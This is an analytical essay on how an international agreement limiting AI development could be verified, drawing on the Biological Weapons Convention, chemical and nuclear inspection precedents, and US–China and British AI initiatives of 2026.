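Chip-based verification would offer the most detail. Each chip would start only with approved software and produce a signed record of its work. Programmers have released a limited version of such records, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried related technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. But the chips would belong to the state under inspection, which would have time and money to defeat their protections. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in security technologies of this type made by Intel and AMD. Baker and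 colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this difficulty because inspectors could add them to existing chips. An inspector might also rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on a trusted computer and compare the results. The weak point is precision, because a 5% margin of error in the sensors at a site with 200,000 H100s would equal 10,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. The most capable network taps would also require manufacturers to redesign equipment that is closely integrated with the chips.

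Finding hidden data centres is a separate task. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but millions of chips were already in use before anyone began tracking them, and inspectors would still have to find those.

The verification layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so a forbidden project of that size would have many potential informants. Defectors were the best source on Biopreparat. This advantage will shrink if AI systems do more of the research and fewer employees know what a laboratory is training.

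Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in these methods, but they expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until engineers build them and specialists try to break them. In August 2026, Daley still called it "conjecture" that monitoring could separate evidence of compliance from other secrets against a hostile state.

### What the drug companies feared

Revill and colleagues report that the American pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries feared the BWC protocol would lead to the theft of commercial secrets. Mahley, the American negotiator, told the House subcommittee that this risk exists whenever outsiders enter a plant. He also worried that a company accused of making biological weapons might struggle to clear its name, even if nobody proved the accusation.

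The chemical industry had accepted inspectors a few years earlier. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, attributes this partly to "historical guilt" over the industry's involvement with chemical weapons. Drug companies had no such history. Guilt is probably not the whole explanation, because chemical companies also secured limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. According to Mahley, American law also barred officials involved in a chemical weapons inspection from reporting other problems they noticed at the plant to domestic regulators.

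The BWC protocol offered protections too. Inspectors could not take samples during routine visits, and under managed access a company could refuse a request and answer the inspectors' question in some other way. Mahley acknowledged these protections before the House Committee on Government Reform but said they could never remove the risk completely. Lacey raised the opposite objection, that a guilty state could use managed access to keep inspectors away from the evidence. Both objections are reasonable. Stronger rights to refuse access would have reassured the drug companies but made the visits less useful.

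Trial visits could have shown how serious the conflict was in practice, but Mahley said the US government had held no official ones at American drug companies. Companies were understandably reluctant to volunteer, because officials could not share what a trial had taught them without telling the host's competitors about its plant. Officials did hold mock inspections at government sites, but Mahley said only that these had raised some of the expected ambiguities about the purpose of biological work. A month earlier, Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, had told the subcommittee that junior White House staff tried to suppress the results. Two weeks after Mahley's testimony, the United States cited commercial secrets in rejecting the protocol, still without an official trial at an American drug plant.

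### AI secrets and cryptographic proofs

AI laboratories have at least as much to lose from inspection. Their most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. A visitor to a vaccine plant might leave with clues about how to make a product, whereas someone who copied the weights would have the product itself. Laboratories also protect their training methods and users' data. Some of their computing may serve armed forces or intelligence agencies, so a check on one training run could reveal which data centres matter to national security.

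Baker and colleagues propose to keep most of this information away from human inspectors. A laboratory would feed its records into a sealed computer that both sides had examined, and the computer would return little more than a pass or a fail. A related cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Under managed access at a vaccine plant, inspectors remember what they see on the production line. These methods would be a real improvement because engineers can restrict what information leaves a sealed computer.

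However, a proof about a declared training run cannot show that no other run took place. To check for other runs, inspectors still need to count chips, check sites or use intelligence, and those methods reveal information beyond whether a run took place.

Daley argues that even harmless-looking results can reveal secrets when an adversary combines them. A series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary could compare both with satellite images, electricity use and hiring, and store the data until better AI systems could analyse it. Improvements in analysis therefore help both inspectors and spies.

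Mahley had given the House subcommittee a similar example from biodefence. An attacker could look for gaps in American defences by comparing the protocol's declarations of biodefence laboratories with its separate declarations of sites that worked with listed diseases.

Daley expects such fears to reinforce themselves. A government worried about spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying. Cryptography can limit what a particular exchange reveals, but governments must still decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments, since seismologists could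 not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

This is a good reason to doubt that cryptography would remove the problem, but Daley does not show that better monitoring would usually make agreement harder. He does not estimate how much a rival would learn from compliance reports beyond what satellites and spies already provide. If a rival would learn very little, sealed computers and proofs could still leave both sides better off. Daley reports that researchers have begun to measure such leaks and have reduced them in six narrow verification tasks, but not yet in a complete system under attack by a state.

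## What the record does and does not show about AI agreements

Several writers on AI governance treat the BWC as a warning. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, using the BWC as its example of what happens without it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) raises the BWC as an objection to its own case for limiting military AI. It says that formal verification proved politically unattainable for biology, and that military AI would probably be even harder to verify.

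In April 2026, about 60 arms control specialists and students analysed databases of past treaties at a two-day Uppsala University event. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, one of the resulting essays, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, warns that if military AI follows the BWC, states will sign treaties but "reporting stays voluntary, and nobody verifies anything".

The argument from the BWC to AI depends on four premises:

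1. The Soviet Union violated the BWC because the treaty had no verification.
2. A treaty signed without verification rarely gains it later.
3. Voluntary declarations give false assurance in the meantime.
4. AI resembles biology in the respects that matter.

If all four are true, governments should settle how to verify an AI agreement before they sign it.

### Would inspections have stopped the Soviet programme?

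Wasil and colleagues argue that Biopreparat stayed hidden until scientists defected because the treaty lacked verification and relied on self-reporting. Inspectors would have had a fair chance of noticing something, because the programme had dozens of sites, but they might not have prevented the violation. The Soviet government set up Biopreparat within about two years of signing the treaty, so it probably never intended to comply. It could have adapted the programme's civilian cover for inspectors, much as its officials did for the American and British visitors of 1991.

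The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection, so it probably would not have signed a BWC with inspectors. It could then have built the same weapons without breaking the treaty.

Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors. It joined in 2013, went on using chemical weapons and obstructed investigators. The convention's member states suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council.

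The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one against another at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. Wasil and colleagues credit this power with a crucial role in the convention's success, but no challenge inspection has ever taken place. The threat of one may still have deterred some states, though it did not deter Syria.

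Iran is better evidence for the value of inspections. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had missed. The inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer monitoring. After Sverdlovsk, the United States strongly suspected a violation but had no way to confirm it for more than a decade. In both cases outsiders got their best leads from informants or intelligence, but in Iran inspectors could confirm the accusation, which gave other governments a finding they could act on.

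Many states may also have complied with the BWC without inspections. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the US government's 2025 compliance report accused Russia and North Korea of violations, and that Russia has accused the United States. Those three are a small share of the treaty's 189 parties, although nobody can be sure about the others without inspections. If most do comply, the likely reasons are a strong norm against these weapons and doubts about their military value. This weakens the claim that every treaty needs verification, but it offers little reassurance about AI, which the leading governments want far more than they ever wanted biological weapons.

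### Can governments add verification later?

The BWC has been in force for 51 years and still has no verification. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. These figures show that verified treaties have become rare, but not how often states add inspections to a treaty that began without them.

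Governments do change their minds about inspection. In 1987 the Soviet Union dropped its objections to inspection and signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk. About thirty of them monitored the factory gate for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, another essay from the Uppsala event. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. American policy on the BWC also shifted twice between 1991 and 2001. A change of government or a new threat can therefore create an opportunity for verification, but the BWC's parties had such an opportunity in the 1990s and failed to use it.

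Nuclear inspection is the best example of verification that improved later. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for undeclared work. Each state decides whether to accept it, and most have. But the IAEA already had inspectors, a budget and a legal right to enter nuclear sites, all of which the BWC's parties would have had to create.

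Finke describes a treaty that began with much less, the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed states to research and left restrictions to later protocols. Two years later, governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. They had planned for that step from the start, whereas the BWC's drafters made no provision for adding verification. The Montreal Protocol also added limits, which is easier than persuading a rival to admit inspectors to its laboratories.

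The BWC suggests that states will struggle to add verification later if the original treaty creates neither an inspection body nor a process for agreeing on one. It does not establish a general rule that verification must come at the beginning. Delay could be especially damaging for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that monitoring will become harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. Biology went through a similar change between 1972 and 2001, when biotechnology grew into a large industry.

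### Do voluntary declarations help or mislead?

The Soviet Union filed CBM reports while Biopreparat was operating, which is the best evidence that voluntary declarations can mislead. But declarations give false assurance only to someone who believes them, and these seem to have given very little assurance of any kind. The United States kept accusing Moscow of violations, and few officials read other countries' reports.

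The BWC's history offers little evidence that its voluntary reports did harm by giving governments an excuse to put off stronger measures. Talks on a protocol with compulsory declarations began eight years after the first reports.

Proposals for similar measures on AI usually present them as a first step. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley. Participants suggested crisis hotlines, shared reports of AI incidents, labels for AI-generated content, and joint exercises to find weaknesses in models. They also wanted developers to publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Voluntary measures are easier to negotiate than a treaty and easier to change as the technology develops. Shoker and colleagues argue that they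 can "start small" and grow into formal rules. Fujimoto and Benz also favour them, because they think it may be too early for arms control on AI.

The workshop report describes several limits. Outsiders often cannot check a system card, and a government might exaggerate or understate what its models can do. A hotline is useful even between governments that don't trust each other, but only if they answer it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary.

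However, Shoker and colleagues wrongly list the BWC among treaties that provide for third-party verification. This obscures the fact that the BWC is one of the longest trials of the approach they recommend. Its voluntary reporting started small and the parties tried to build on it, but after almost forty years it is still voluntary and nobody checks the reports. Voluntary measures make sense when governments will accept nothing stronger, but there is little reason to expect them to develop into verification unless governments separately agree to it.

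### How closely does AI resemble biology?

Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why verification failed for the BWC: it involved many governments and companies, research capability had spread around the world, and most of the technology was dual-use. They expect military AI to be harder to verify because software is intangible, changes quickly and depends on complex supply chains.

This argument is convincing for small military programs, such as software that helps a drone recognise targets, but much less so for the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Fujimoto and Benz themselves propose research on monitoring the computing power behind military AI. They suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in general-purpose ones, but nobody has tested this.

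The advantage over biology also depends on how strict an agreement is. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. They would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second typical of each chip, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in:

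10^22 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

Sixteen chips would need almost five years to reach the banned amount of training compute. Finding them would be much more like finding a small biological laboratory than finding a data centre that draws 40 megawatts. The limits are low because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, but such low limits would give up much of what makes AI easier to inspect than biology.

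An AI agreement could also start with fewer countries. The Ad Hoc Group was open to every BWC party, and any of them could obstruct it. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. Two governments could therefore negotiate limits on the most advanced models without Russia's or Iran's consent. They would eventually need other countries to join, since the next country might catch up within a couple of years, according to Scher and colleagues.

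Private companies lead AI development and know far more about it than most governments do. They also move faster than diplomats. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors might have to revise their procedures several times before governments finished ratifying the original ones.

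The biggest political difference between biological weapons and AI is how much governments think they could gain from them. The United States saw little use for the biological weapons it gave up in 1969. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power has much more reason to cheat, and to fear that its rival will. It may also suspect that an agreement is meant to keep its rival ahead. The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to research cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance. China could see a freeze on AI the same way while the United States is ahead.

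Fear of the technology could make states more willing to accept verification. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, which were unprecedented at the time, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thought states would be less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI because they gave its risks a fairly low priority, but added that this could change. Leaders now discuss those risks at summits, but they have not yet offered to let one another's inspectors into their data centres.

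Wasil and colleagues mistakenly attribute the protocol text that the United States rejected in 2001 to VEREX, and so miss some of the political parallels with AI. VEREX had only assessed possible measures. Diplomats in the Ad Hoc Group wrote the text, while Russia argued over definitions and several developing countries over export controls. A reader of Wasil and colleagues' account would think that a technical proposal had failed because of American worries about secrecy and effectiveness. AI talks could easily run into the other disputes too, since the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China could ask for an end to those controls in return for accepting inspectors.

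Despite these differences, the BWC is useful as a warning about approaches that are likely to fail. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that a precedent can be useful in this way even when the technologies are quite different. But the BWC is a poor basis for predicting whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement, because that depends so much on what the agreement limits.

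### Lessons for an AI agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes verification from the start. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and allow challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues propose introducing these measures in stages, but admit that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. Insisting on verification before signing could therefore delay any agreement for years. Britain preferred an unverified ban on biological weapons to no ban, which was fairly safe because Western governments did not expect a cheating state to gain much. The same choice would be riskier for AI if a state that complied could fall permanently behind one that cheated.

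Negotiators would also need to involve industry early. The US government rejected the BWC protocol without ever making an official trial visit to a drug company's plant to test the industry's fears about secrecy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the chemical weapons organisation as a model for working with companies. They also note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would have trouble hiring people who understood what they were inspecting, and the companies under inspection could hire them away.

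Wan and colleagues suggest getting around vetoes by copying the talks that banned cluster munitions. A group of states, frustrated by the consensus rule in an existing UN forum, started those talks as a separate process in 2007. They agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. This approach can build a norm, but it would do little to restrain frontier AI if the two leading countries stayed out.

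Scher and colleagues would instead put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which would give each a great deal of power to protect itself. A better precedent may be the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. Under that rule, an accused state can keep its seat on the council but cannot block an inspection alone.

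Even that rule fails if nobody asks for an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say governments tend not to make formal accusations against a state with a powerful protector. They propose continuously monitoring electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with anomalies triggering inspections automatically. Governments would then avoid the political consequences of accusing another state, but they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an anomaly. If they set the threshold too low, inspectors would spend their time on false alarms, and if they set it too high, a state could learn to stay just below it. A state could still refuse to let inspectors in, although everyone would at least see that it had refused.

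### The initiatives of November 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but without a specific definition. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

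They have announced no way to check it either, and this promise would be unusually hard to verify. Inspectors couldn't tell from counting chips whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the software recommended. They would need to see command procedures and records of real operations, which armed forces guard closely. A limit on large training runs would be much easier to monitor.

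The two countries had already agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel is a confidence-building measure of the kind the OpenAI workshop recommended. It could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it would not reveal a secret project. If Washington and Beijing want something stronger, they could begin by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses in past arms control treaties, all bilateral.

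Britain's proposal covers checking in more detail. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami.

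Burnham has already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the plan involves industry from an early stage. The experts would check companies, but the announcement does not mention states inspecting one another, who would appoint the experts, or whether they could enter a foreign laboratory. A government could sign the compact, let experts examine its commercial developers and run a secret military project elsewhere, much as the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme behind civilian institutes.

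Britain also has to win over governments that want different things. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could insist on removing the independent checks before agreeing to the text.
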